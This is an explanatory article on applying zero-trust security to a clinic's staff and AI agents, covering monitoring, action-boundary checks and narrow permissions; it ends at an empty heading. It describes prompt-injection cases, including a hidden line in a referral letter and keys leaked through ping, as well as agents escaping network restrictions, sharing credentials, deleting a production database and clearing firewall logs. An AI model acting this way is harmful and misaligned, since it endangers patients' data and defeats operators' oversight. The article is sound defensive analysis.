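# Zero-Trust Security for People and AI Agents Without Total Surveillance

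## What zero trust is and why it tends toward watching everything

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which a system checks every request before allowing it, rather than granting access because of where the request comes from or who owns the device that sent it. The system authenticates the requester (establishes who or what it is) and authorises the request (establishes that this requester may do this particular thing). The requester, or subject, may be a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools it can act through, such as mail, files, databases or payments.

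Checking a request requires information about whoever makes it, and more information usually makes for a better check. An organisation that takes zero trust seriously therefore always has a reason to record more of what its staff and software do. How much protection would remain without that recording depends on the action. For example, a clinic group with 200 staff and 30 AI agents might hold patient records, run a payment system and operate its own language model with 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), which take up 140 GB at two bytes each. The clinic has to stop a stolen account from emptying the record database, but it would rather do so without reading every nurse's messages.

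### From the guarded network to the single request

Organisations used to guard the edge of their network. A firewall blocked outsiders, and anyone logged in inside it could reach a broad range of systems. An attacker who got one receptionist to open an infected attachment could then move from the receptionist's computer to the payment server. Remote work, personal phones and cloud services weakened this defence further, because the network no longer had a single edge to guard.

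The US Department of Defense and its information systems agency did early work on a design called "black core", which moved protection from the network perimeter to individual transactions. In 2004 an industry group, the Jericho Forum, publicised the case against trusting a machine because of its location on the network. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name "zero trust". *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard, Special Publication 800-207.

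They illustrate the problem with an airport. Passengers pass one security checkpoint and then wander among the gates, where everyone counts as trusted because everyone passed the same checkpoint. Zero trust shrinks that area by moving the checkpoint towards the thing it protects, in the clinic's case from the edge of the network to the front of the patient database. Seven tenets spell this out:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
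2. The organisation secures all communication, whatever network it crosses. A request from inside the building must meet the same requirements as one from a café.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges that the task allows. Permission to open the appointment calendar opens nothing in payroll.
4. A dynamic policy determines access. It draws on the subject's identity, the application and the state of the device, and it may draw on behaviour too, such as departures from the subject's usual pattern.
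5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of every device it owns or admits.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and the system may repeat them while the work goes on.
7. The organisation collects "as much information as possible" about its devices, network and communications, and uses it to improve security.

Rose and colleagues call these tenets ideals and accept that few organisations will meet all of them fully. Tenets 1 to 3 limit what a subject can reach. From tenet 4 onwards, the tenets rely increasingly on observation, and tenet 7 sets no limit on how much is observed.

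### The path of one request

Suppose a payroll clerk at the clinic wants to open the staff database from her work laptop. A small program on the laptop, which the standard calls a "device agent" (unrelated to AI agents), forwards the request to a component called the policy administrator. The administrator passes the request to the policy engine, which grants or denies it and logs the decision. If the engine grants the request, the administrator opens a channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database, and supplies what the two ends need, such as a session key. Encrypted data then flows until the clerk finishes, the session times out or the administrator closes the channel.

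The policy engine and policy administrator together form the policy decision point, which decides whether a request may go ahead. The gateway and the laptop program form the policy enforcement point, which lets the request through or blocks it. For this decision the system needs the clerk's identity, the condition of her laptop, the name of the database and the policy, but not the contents of the half-written letter in her other window.

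Four ideas older than the term zero trust explain why such a check can work. A *reference monitor* is a trusted mechanism that checks every request against the policy before the request takes effect. Here, the decision and enforcement points serve as the reference monitor. *Complete mediation* requires that no route to a protected resource bypass the check. Rose and colleagues apply this requirement to networks, where nobody should be able to reach a resource without going through an enforcement point. If the clinic's database also accepts connections from a forgotten backup server, whoever controls that server can bypass the gateway.

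The *trusted computing base* is the set of components that must work correctly for a system to be secure. In a zero-trust network it includes the policy engine and the policy administrator, since an attacker who takes over the administrator can grant access that the policy would have denied. The standard therefore requires organisations to log every configuration change to these components and keep it open to audit. *Least privilege* means giving a subject only the permissions it needs for its task, and only for as long as it needs them.

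The standard's model does not fully put these ideas into practice. Tenet 3 grants access by the session, and the check on the subject may have taken place only "sometime recently". Once the clerk's channel is open, a gateway that checks only sessions will allow a request for 200 records as readily as a request for one. Rose and colleagues also concede that an attacker with a personnel officer's credentials and laptop may still get into the employee database. An organisation can respond by making permissions finer, so that the gateway judges each read and each export separately, or by watching the clerk for unusual behaviour. The standard calls for access rules to be as granular as possible, but it relies mostly on monitoring to counter the misuse of valid credentials.

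### Rules, scores and histories

The monitoring comes from the standard's "trust algorithm", the procedure the policy engine uses to decide on each request. The algorithm takes in the request, a database of subjects and their privileges, a database of devices and their condition, the resource's requirements, and intelligence about current attacks. Its designer has two choices to make.

One is between fixed criteria and a running score. Under fixed criteria the engine grants a request only if every condition holds: valid login, patched laptop, right role. Under a score it gives each source of information a value x and a weight w, and in the simplest version grants the request if

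w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T,

where T is a threshold that the organisation sets for the resource. Suppose the clinic weights login at 0.4, device at 0.3 and usual behaviour at 0.3, with a threshold of 0.75. A nurse with a perfect login and a perfect laptop who is covering an unfamiliar night shift scores 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.7, and the system turns her away. Fixed criteria on login and device would have let her in. The weights may also sit inside a vendor's proprietary algorithm (some systems now let a language model compute the score), and then the clinic may be unable to tell her what went wrong.

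The other choice is whether to judge each request alone or against the subject's history. Rose and colleagues call these variants singular and contextual. Their example is a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If she suddenly opens more than 100, a contextual algorithm can raise an alert, whereas a singular one may miss the change because each request is permitted. They consider the contextual kind ideal, and say that a contextual algorithm that also keeps scores offers the most flexible control. This combination also needs the most data, because the engine must hold some state on every subject and the enforcement points must keep reporting behaviour to it.

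The example doesn't show that histories are needed, though, because a written limit of 100 records a day would catch the same officer. Enforcing it would take a single counter that resets at midnight, and nobody would need to know when she usually works or what she usually opens. A thief who took only 30 records a day would evade both the limit and the alert. Histories do catch some things a counter misses, as in another of the standard's cases, where an accountant's account logs in at three in the morning from an unknown place. The argument for keeping histories depends on cases like that, and on how often simpler rules would fail to cover them.

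### What the standard does with the data

Tenet 7 leads Rose and colleagues to require that an organisation be able to observe all traffic on its network and record the packets, even those it cannot read. In section 5.4, on visibility, they acknowledge that much of the traffic, possibly most, will be opaque to monitoring tools. They propose collecting metadata about this traffic, such as source and destination addresses, and using machine learning to sort it into valid and possibly malicious. The organisation therefore still monitors just as many people when their traffic is encrypted, but through metadata instead of content.

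Section 5.5 warns that scans, traffic and metadata kept for later analysis become a target, because they show an attacker how the organisation works and where to go next. The tool that holds the access policies is just as useful to an attacker, since it shows which accounts are worth stealing. The section recommends putting the tightest access restrictions on both.

Section 6.2 acknowledges that logged traffic may contain private information. It advises organisations to identify the risks of intercepting, scanning and logging traffic, and suggests informing users, educating them, or obtaining consent through a login page or banner. A banner that employees must accept to start work is weak consent, and workplace and privacy law may require more. Neither section tells an organisation to collect less. Tenet 7 covers devices, traffic and access requests, and the document never calls for collecting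 anyone's drafts or thoughts, but recorded traffic includes whatever people send.

### Action boundary and internal state

Another option is to draw the line between what a subject does and what lies behind it. The *action boundary* is the set of interfaces through which a subject reads or changes anything protected. *Internal state* is everything else about the subject. For a person, it means drafts, private messages and habits. For a model, it means its activations (the numbers the network computes while processing text), its reasoning text and its context (all the material available to it at that moment).

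A doctor at the clinic crosses the action boundary when she submits a prescription. The two versions she typed and deleted are internal state. An AI agent crosses the boundary when it calls the payment system to send €4,000 to a supplier. The reasoning it generated before the call is internal state.

Whether something counts as thinking or as an action depends on the interface it goes through, whatever the content looks like. A doctor who saves notes into the shared patient file changes a protected record, however rough the notes are. An agent that includes a patient's name in a web search sends that name outside the clinic, even if the search looks like part of its thinking.

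Each record the doctor opens is an event at the boundary, and the clinic has good reason to log it. A year of these events reveals her habits, including when she works, whom she treats and how fast. A contextual trust algorithm builds such profiles on purpose. Confining the checks to the boundary is therefore not enough unless the clinic also limits what anyone may assemble from the logs.

### What changes when the subject is an AI agent

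Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into a task the attacker had no right to perform, and that such agents might authenticate with a simple key where a person would need several factors. They had automated security tools in mind. Agents built on language models now do ordinary office work, and they differ from the payroll clerk in ways that make both permissions and monitoring harder to manage.

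*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, warns that AI agents can outpace human monitoring. An agent can request in seconds the 20 or 30 records that fill a personnel officer's day, so the loss may already have happened when somebody reads an alert an hour later. *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a commentary in FedScoop, likewise argues that "visibility alone does not control behavior".

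Agents also multiply, because software is easy to copy and some agents start sub-agents for parts of a task, sometimes without the people in charge seeing it. Copies that share one key look like a single subject in the logs. They are also likely to share weaknesses, so a malicious email that works on one of the clinic's 30 agents will probably work on others built on the same model.

Such an email would be a case of *prompt injection*, in which instructions are hidden in material an AI agent reads and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. The attack is possible because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads together as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports that Felipe Fernandez of the security firm Fortinet Federal described, at a Washington conference in October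 2026, how a web page or a tool's output can become part of the context a model works from. A referral letter to the clinic, for example, could contain a line in white type asking the reader to forward the patient's file to an outside address. A receptionist would not see the line, but an agent processing the letter might follow it. Authentication would not help, because the agent is genuine and its credentials are valid. Security engineers call a trusted program that an outsider misuses in this way a confused deputy.

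Finally, an agent often has no fixed task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list the pursuit of underspecified objectives among the features that distinguish agents from earlier systems. They describe an update agent with broad write access that is asked to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports a real case from the spring of 2026 at PocketOS, a software company serving automotive businesses. An agent on a routine job ran into mismatched credentials and deleted the production database along with its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. On his account, removing that permission would have prevented the loss, whereas a record of the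 agent's reasoning might only have explained it afterwards.

The lack of a fixed task also weakens the contextual trust algorithm. A personnel officer's past activity is a fair guide to what she will do next. But an agent may summarise letters in the morning and reconcile invoices in the afternoon, and the same prompt can lead it to different actions on different runs. A baseline loose enough to allow this variation will miss a good deal of misuse, while a tight one will raise frequent false alarms.

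### The official position since May 2026

The guidance comes from the cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May with a summary that recommends both limited access and continuous monitoring. The full text recommends both in more detail.

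The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, should limit its privileges to the minimum for the task, and should have a central policy decision point verify identity and authorisation for each request. They refer readers to NIST's zero-trust standard for the general scheme. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a stricter limit than most adopters will like. A clinic that lets an agent open patient records is not following that advice, so it is even more important that the clinic keep the agent's permissions narrow.

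The agencies say operators should monitor all of an agent's operations, "including internal processes, not just the inputs and outputs". This covers user prompts, tool calls, interactions with memory and internal reasoning. They also recommend trust scores that fall when an agent behaves anomalously. Their best reason for such broad monitoring is the risk of deception. Some AI systems have given false information or hidden what they could do, and operators need a record of an agent's stated intentions to compare them with its conduct.

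The same document also gives reasons against such monitoring. Long reasoning chains produce very large logs, which the agencies describe as often repetitive, loosely structured or unnecessary for effective oversight. The agencies give no measurement of how many incidents the monitoring would catch that narrow permissions would not prevent. An agent's context also contains whatever the agent has read, so a full log of the clinic's 30 agents would amount to a second copy of many patient records, in the kind of store that section 5.5 of the NIST standard identifies as a target.

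The recommendation to combine restricted privileges with continuous monitoring still stands. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) was published in July and last modified in September. MeriTalk reports that, at the October conference, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture wanted both measures, partly because his department lacks the staff to put a person at every step.

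NIST's newest text, published on 27 October 2026, has a different emphasis. It sets out ten design tenets for agent identity, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The tenets separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, make its access minimal and revocable, and call for a tamper-evident record of its actions. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every one of them.

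## Listing the dangerous actions and deciding what can be blocked without inspection

A zero-trust design begins with a list of what must not happen. The clinic group can start by listing what it has to protect: patient records, the money in the payment system, the 140 GB of model weights, the systems that keep the practice open, and the health of its patients. It writes the worst plausible outcome beside each asset, then works backwards from that outcome to the last action a check could still stop.

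The last action is the useful one because the same harm can start in many ways. A patient's file might leave the clinic because a receptionist believed a caller, because a thief had her password, or because an agent followed an instruction hidden in a referral letter. In each case the file has to go to an outside address, so a check on sending works without knowing why the file is being sent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several other institutions, has the same objective of preventing prohibited actions whatever their cause.

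The list of dangerous actions has to stay short. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated hazard analysis of an assistant for electronic medical records that produced 5,138 candidate requirements. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) offers a more practical starting point, with five classes of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, and changing a configuration or device. The clinic's table draws on these classes and adds reading, prescribing and advising.

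| Worst outcome | Last action a check can stop | How staff or agents might come to do it | Does the action alone reveal the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the file of a patient they are not treating | Opening the record | A curious nurse; an agent with access to the whole database | Yes, if the request names the patient and the check can look up who treats them |
| Patient records reach an outsider | Sending an email, upload or web request out of the clinic | A deceived receptionist; an agent following a hidden instruction | Partly: the destination shows, but the danger depends on what the sender read earlier |
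| The database and its backups are gone | Running the delete command | An administrator on the wrong server; an agent clearing an error | Yes |
| A fraudster receives a payment | Submitting the transfer | A clerk or an agent working from a forged invoice | Partly: amount and payee show, the forgery does not |
| A thief holds a copy of the language model | Moving weight files out of their store | An engineer's stolen account; an agent with storage access | Yes for a large transfer; small pieces need a running total |
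| A subject widens its own access or stops the logs | Changing a permission or security setting | A dishonest administrator; an agent removing an obstacle | Yes |
| A patient gets a dangerous prescription | Submitting the prescription | A tired doctor; an agent that misread a chart | Partly: an excessive dose shows, the wrong drug at a normal dose does not |
| A patient acts on harmful advice | Sending the reply | A careless member of staff; an agent that invents a fact | No |

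Whether a clinic can block unauthorized record access without inspection depends on how much detail the request includes. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes a gym agent whose permissions specified which function it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. Similarly, a clinic check that receives only "open a record" can't determine whose record the request is for.

Hong and colleagues give a rough idea of how much such checks can cover. They found that ordinary program code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for an airline assistant, 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant, and 34 of 57 for the medical-record assistant. A language model wrote the medical requirements, so that share may not match a real clinic's. The remaining requirements concerned tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a procedure, and common sense.

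### What a monitor can enforce from actions alone

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out what a monitor can enforce by observing a system's steps one by one and stopping the system when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has no information about what the system will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

Write σ for one execution, meaning the whole sequence of actions, and P(σ) for "the policy accepts σ". Schneider derives three conditions:

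1. The policy judges each execution by itself, without comparing it with others.
2. If a beginning τ is unacceptable, so is every continuation of it: ¬P(τ) ⇒ ¬P(τσ) for every σ. The system might halt at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later steps will repair it.
3. Every unacceptable execution goes wrong after a finite number of steps: ¬P(σ) ⇒ ¬P(σ[..i]) for some i, where σ[..i] is the first i actions.

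Policies that meet all three are *safety properties*, which require that a specific bad thing never happens. "No single payment above €10,000" is a safety property because any execution that violates it contains an identifiable payment that broke the limit. "Every urgent lab result eventually reaches a doctor" is not, because a result that has waited a week might still arrive. Adding a one-hour deadline makes it a safety property, but the monitor still cannot enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor stops the software. The clinic can instead raise an alarm when the hour is up.

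The result carries over to AI agents. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers a gate that must decide on each tool call before the call takes irreversible effect. If the gate receives correct facts, it can enforce exactly the safety properties its memory can track, without blocking any compliant sequence of actions. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for agent skills, is built around the same limit.

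Safety properties are also easy to combine, because several monitors running together enforce all their policies at once. The clinic can therefore write one small rule per row of the table. Forbidding more actions never violates a safety property, so a clinic could comply by blocking everything, but then it couldn't treat patients.

### One automaton, state by state

Schneider describes these policies with a *security automaton*, which has a set of states, a starting state, and rules for moving between states as actions arrive. If the current state has no rule for an action, that action is forbidden. His first example prohibits sending messages after reading a file. The clinic's version, "no external message after reading a patient record", needs two states, here called Clean and Exposed.

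| Current state | Proposed action | Decision | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Open a patient record | Allow | Exposed |
| Clean | Anything else, including an external message | Allow | Clean |
| Exposed | Send an external message | Block | Exposed |
| Exposed | Anything else | Allow | Exposed |

Suppose an agent starts work in Clean. It emails a supplier about printer paper, and the monitor allows the message. It opens the appointment calendar and stays in Clean. Then it opens a patient's record to check an insurance number, which is also allowed but moves it to Exposed. It can still write a note for the billing office. When it tries to email the supplier again, the monitor refuses, even if the email is only about paper. (Schneider's monitor would shut the agent down at that point. He notes that a monitor which may either refuse the step or halt the system can enforce no additional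 policies.)

To do this the monitor stores one bit per session. It needs no copy of the record, the email or the agent's reasoning.

The rule is restrictive because a subject that becomes Exposed stays Exposed for the rest of the session. A new session can return an agent to Clean if its context and stored memory no longer hold anything from the record. Logging out doesn't return a nurse to Clean, because she still remembers what she read. A doctor who writes to outside laboratories all day could not work under the rule. It suits an agent with one narrow job. For other subjects, the clinic needs finer rules, such as lists of approved recipients or labels that stay attached to the data.

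The automaton also depends on a correct definition of "external message". Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send messages, some hard to find, and that the definition must include them all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which instructions hidden in a code file told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys and then run `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. The tool required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`. Because `ping` first looks up the other computer's name, and the attacker had arranged for the stolen keys to form part of that name, the lookup could send the keys out.

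Narrow tools make dangerous actions easier to define correctly. *Tether* (2026) includes a rule against uploading a file copied from a protected one. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, the rule can refer to those operations directly. A general command line receives every action as a string of text, so the rule can only approximate what it is meant to block. A clinic agent that books appointments doesn't need a command line.

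### Why information flow can only be approximated

The clinic's real goal is to keep any information in a patient's record from reaching an outsider, whether or not anyone sends the record itself. This is an information-flow policy, which fails Schneider's first condition.

Suppose an agent reads an HIV test result and then sends an insurer a routine letter that ends with either "Regards" or "Kind regards". If the choice has nothing to do with the test, all four combinations of result and ending can occur, and the letter reveals nothing about the result. If the agent instead always writes "Kind regards" after a positive result and "Regards" after a negative one, only two of the four combinations remain. Both were harmless before, but an insurer who knows the pattern can now tell the result from the ending.

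A monitor that judges one execution at a time cannot distinguish these situations, because the same letter may follow the same test result in both. Whether there is a leak also depends on what would have happened had the result been different. Such a monitor can prevent the leak only by enforcing a stricter rule that also blocks some innocent behaviour. The Clean and Exposed automaton does this by blocking the letter whichever ending it has.

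### What a check needs besides the action

Several rows of the table are marked "partly", and the missing information is often an earlier event. Kekatos and colleagues tested monitors that check for earlier events in recorded agent runs, using messages, tool calls and results but no internal reasoning. Their general rules required an approval before each risky action. On runs of GPT-4o from the AgentDojo benchmark, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

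Because the recordings contained no approvals, the rule "no transfer without approval" flagged every transfer, including legitimate ones. The clinic's monitor needs a trustworthy record of who approved what, and for payments it also needs to establish where the payee's details came from. Kekatos and colleagues found that one planted line could defeat a simple check of origin in 94–99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the lookup that produced them prevented this. At the clinic, an account number would have to come from the supplier register, even if an invoice includes a claim that the number was verified.

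The monitor can also require the agent to state briefly what an action is for. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), the agent declares its purpose, target, limits and destination in fixed fields, and the server compares them with facts it already holds. The server can refuse an action if the declaration is false, but it never grants extra permission because of a declaration, however persuasive, and it does not use the agent's hidden reasoning. The checker let through none of 96 contradictions, but Zhu and Wang wrote the test scenarios themselves, so the result supports the design more than it measures resistance to attackers.

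Some rules depend on meaning, so checks that enforce them can make mistakes. In Ray's example of an assistant that handles email and payments, a gate can exactly enforce a daily cap per recipient or a ban on sending after the user withdraws access. But enforcing "Never email personal information to an unapproved recipient" requires a judge to decide what counts as personal information. In one of Ray's experiments, a small language model screened an agent's calls, and successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. The model also blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%.

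### Treating the model as untrusted

All these checks run outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that they should, and compares the model to a program running under an operating system. The operating system restricts which files and devices the program can reach, without relying on the program to be trustworthy or well written, and it has to withstand any request a hostile program makes.

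In the clinic, the trusted computing base includes the policy, the reference monitor and the mechanisms that isolate the agent, but not the model. An authorised person sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can make it more permissive. The argument doesn't depend on the model behaving well, so it still holds if the clinic replaces the model.

The researchers support the position with eleven real attacks, which they trace to failures of established security principles. Their reading is plausible, but they explain only in hindsight how the principles could have prevented the attacks, and do not rerun the attacks against a system that follows them. They also classify all eleven as failures of secure information flow, a kind of policy that a monitor can enforce only approximately, so much of the protection they hope for will come from rules that also block some legitimate work.

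The researchers argue that even robust models need outside rules, because natural-language instructions are ambiguous, a model's behaviour can vary from run to run, and attackers can change the input until the model fails. They accept that defences inside the model can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that outside controls take effort and make agents less useful. Hong and colleagues' results support the case for outside rules. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut rule-breaking in their airline tasks, but only from 52% to 20%. Newer models may do better still, but a few lines of code can guarantee that nobody cancels a flight that has already flown.

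Risk can also grow while the failure rate falls. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's engineers say that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage one failure could do has grown with the model's access. Suppose the clinic's agent goes wrong in one task in 1,000 and can reach 1,000 records. A better model goes wrong in one task in 10,000, so the clinic lets it reach 20,000 records. If each failure exposes every record within reach, the expected number of records exposed per task doubles from one to two.

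The opposite objection is that no enclosure will hold a sufficiently capable model. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) warns that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to isolate what runs inside it, has too many exploitable parts to contain an agent skilled at hacking. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, agents under test got past network restrictions through a shared service. The researchers attribute this to incomplete enforcement of the principles and deny that it shows containment is inherently ineffective.

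This reply is weaker than the one about robust models, because one can describe almost any escape afterwards as incomplete enforcement. Its stronger point is the practical one that people can read explicit rules, analyse them, and tighten them without losing earlier restrictions, provided the enforcement works. The clinic can also reduce the problem by giving the agent six narrow tools and no means of running its own code. The agent then has far less to attack than it would with a whole virtual machine, although the tools and the gateway may still have flaws.

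Neither reply helps if the clinic writes the wrong rule. The researchers acknowledge this limit: "Policy enforcement does not establish that the policy captures intended constraints". If the clinic caps each payment at €5,000, a fraudster can send ten invoices for €4,900, and even a perfect monitor will pass them all.

A language model can translate the clinic's wishes into formal rules, but somebody has to confirm that the rules match the wishes in every situation that could arise. Because the wishes are in ordinary language, any automatic comparison is uncertain. Simple rules help somewhat. Ray proves that no program can always determine whether a policy forbids anything at all if the rule language is sufficiently expressive, but that a program can always do so for a restricted language that covers caps and withdrawn permissions. Even then, the payments manager has to read the cap and think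 of the ten invoices.

### Harms that look innocent one action at a time

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that the guarantees of runtime monitors cover only one step or a short series of steps, and that no current system can reliably ensure at scale that a task made up of safe actions is itself safe. In the clinic, the harms that individually safe actions can add up to include slow copying, persuasion and bad advice.

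A cumulative limit helps prevent slow copying. At 200 MB a day, a thief would need 700 days to remove the model's 140 GB of weights. A limit of 1 GB per transfer would never stop this, but a 1 GB limit on the total transferred, with no reset, would be reached after five days. The clinic can set such a limit because ordinary work rarely moves weights out of their store.

Patient records are harder to protect, because staff have to read them to do their jobs. A thief who keeps to 30 records a day still reaches 6,600 in a year of 220 working days. The clinic could find files opened without a reason by checking each one against the appointment list, which wouldn't require anyone to read the files. This check would miss a nurse who copies her own patients' files, especially if she photographs the screen. To catch her, the clinic would need evidence beyond the access checks, such as a complaint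 or a search of her devices, and it should have specific grounds before it investigates her.

The clinic can block a prescription above a written maximum dose, but no such limit will catch a reply that tells a patient to ignore chest pain, because the harm is in what the reply means. A person or another model has to read it. This inspection can be limited to messages sent to patients, which have already crossed the action boundary, and need not include drafts or reasoning. A clinician might review every reply that mentions a listed emergency symptom and a sample of the rest.

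An agent may persuade someone else to take the harmful action. For example, it could spend a week convincing a payment clerk that a new supplier is genuine, without breaking a rule in any message. The clerk then approves the transfer with her own valid permission. Reading the agent's conversations with the clerks who approve its payments might catch this, and would intrude less than reading everyone's messages. The clinic should first establish that calling the supplier, on a number from the clinic's own register, would not be enough.

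## Giving each person and agent an identity and narrow, short-lived permissions

Most of the rules in the clinic's table depend on who is asking. A check that looks up which nurse treats a patient can't work if the request arrives under a shared password, or if an agent sends it under a doctor's login. The clinic therefore has to give each person and agent a separate identity, and give every request a permission that covers little more than the task.

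### Why an agent should not borrow its user's login

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a paper about a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing file. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing data. The compiler had authority from both the user and its own installation, and its request to the operating system didn't specify which applied.

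An AI agent that serves several employees is in the same position. Suppose the clinic lets its scheduling agent read patient records because clinicians sometimes ask it which appointments are urgent. A receptionist who has no right to read records asks the agent to move an appointment and include the patient's latest test result in the confirmation. The database grants the agent's request for the result because the agent is allowed to read records. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may also act for several people within a single task, which can make it hard to tell whose request led to a particular call.

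Running the agent under the clinician's login would not help. The receptionist's request would reach the database with all of the clinician's rights, including the right to prescribe, and the log would show that the clinician opened the file. The clinic could cut off a misbehaving agent only by locking out the clinician too. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns that people now commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. This is especially harmful where an organisation must be able to prove later who did what, as with payments and shared health information.

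In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, offers a rule for choosing an agent's identity. An agent doing a job for the business runs as itself, with permissions for that job. An agent doing a task for one person also has its own identity, but each request carries that person's identity too, and the agent can do only what both are permitted to do. At the clinic, an agent that reminds every patient of tomorrow's appointment would run as itself. The scheduling agent works for whoever asks, so it could open a record for the clinician but not for the receptionist.

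This rule applies to the agent's calls but not to its context. If the agent keeps one context for all its users, a test result it read for the clinician could still turn up in a reply to the receptionist. The clinic should start a separate session for each person.

### Issuing one permission, step by step

Suppose a clinician falls ill on Thursday and asks the scheduling agent to move her 14 Friday appointments to the following week and tell the patients.

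The scheduling agent first has to prove its identity. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for identifying running programs, lets it do this without a stored password, which anyone who copied it could use. A helper on the machine checks details of the program making the request, such as its software image and system account, against a list the clinic has registered. If they match, the helper gives the program a short-lived cryptographic certificate that contains the agent's name and establishes only which program is calling. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) includes SPIFFE among the standards NIST may use for agents, along with SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts.

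**Delegating the task.** OAuth is a standard that lets a person authorise a program to act for her at a service without giving it her password. The clinician signs in at an authorisation server, which issues the agent a token, a piece of data that represents what its holder may do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, uses OAuth as its main method of authorisation. Since June 2025, its specification has required tool servers to reject tokens issued for other servers and forbidden them to pass on a client's token. If the records database enforces the first rule, a compromised calendar server can't use the agent's calendar token there. The specification has treated authorisation as optional, so the clinic needs to check that the tools it installs use it.

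Token exchange, an extension of OAuth, puts the clinician's and the agent's identities in one token. The agent sends the authorisation server the clinician's token and proof of its own identity, and the server returns a new token that lists the clinician as the subject and the agent as the actor. If the agent hands work to a sub-agent, another exchange can add the sub-agent and keep the earlier identities. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can limit the token to changing 14 listed appointments rather than the whole calendar.

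Ordinary tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST's post notes that people often leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. An OAuth extension called DPoP ties a token to a private key that the agent creates and keeps. The authorisation server writes a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token. With every call, the agent signs a short statement of the time and the address it is calling, and the calendar server checks the signature against the fingerprint. Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it without the private key. Someone who controls the agent's machine may be able to steal both the token and the key, or have the agent make the calls.

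A short expiry time limits how many calls a thief can make with a stolen token. At two calls a second, a token with 5 minutes left allows 600 calls (2 × 300), and one with 8 hours left allows 57,600 (2 × 28,800). If each call opened a different patient's record, even 600 would be a serious breach, so the token also needs narrow permissions. A token limited to 14 appointments exposes only those 14, however many calls the thief makes.

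Thakker warns that a short expiry achieves little if a refresh token is stored beside the access token. The agent uses the refresh token, a longer-lived credential, to get new access tokens, and a thief could do the same. The clinic can limit this risk by refusing renewal once the appointments have moved.

A service can usually check a signed token without contacting the server that issued it. This is quick, but it makes permissions hard to cancel early. If the clinic cancels the agent's permission at 14:00, a calendar that checks only signatures will accept a 5-minute token issued at 13:59 until 14:04. If the calendar instead checked with the issuer on every call, cancellation would take effect immediately, but the calendar would depend on the issuer being available, and the issuer would build up a history of what each employee's agents do. The clinic can accept a delay of up to five minutes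 for appointments, but it has better reason to check every time for payments and deletions.

The clinic also has to remove identities it no longer needs. The Kantara Initiative, an identity organisation, warns about identities that outlive their agents and dormant credentials that attackers can exploit, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, agents found working credentials and shared them with one another. Credentials are harder to share when using them also requires the holder's private key.

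Keeping the token away from the agent is safer still. Thakker recommends a proxy that checks the agent's identity, fetches a short-lived credential for one call and attaches it to the outgoing request. A hijacked agent can't leak a credential it never had, but it can still ask the proxy to make a harmful call. A proxy that attaches credentials to any request is another confused deputy, so the proxy needs separate permissions for each agent and a list of allowed destinations.

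### Narrowing the permission as it passes on

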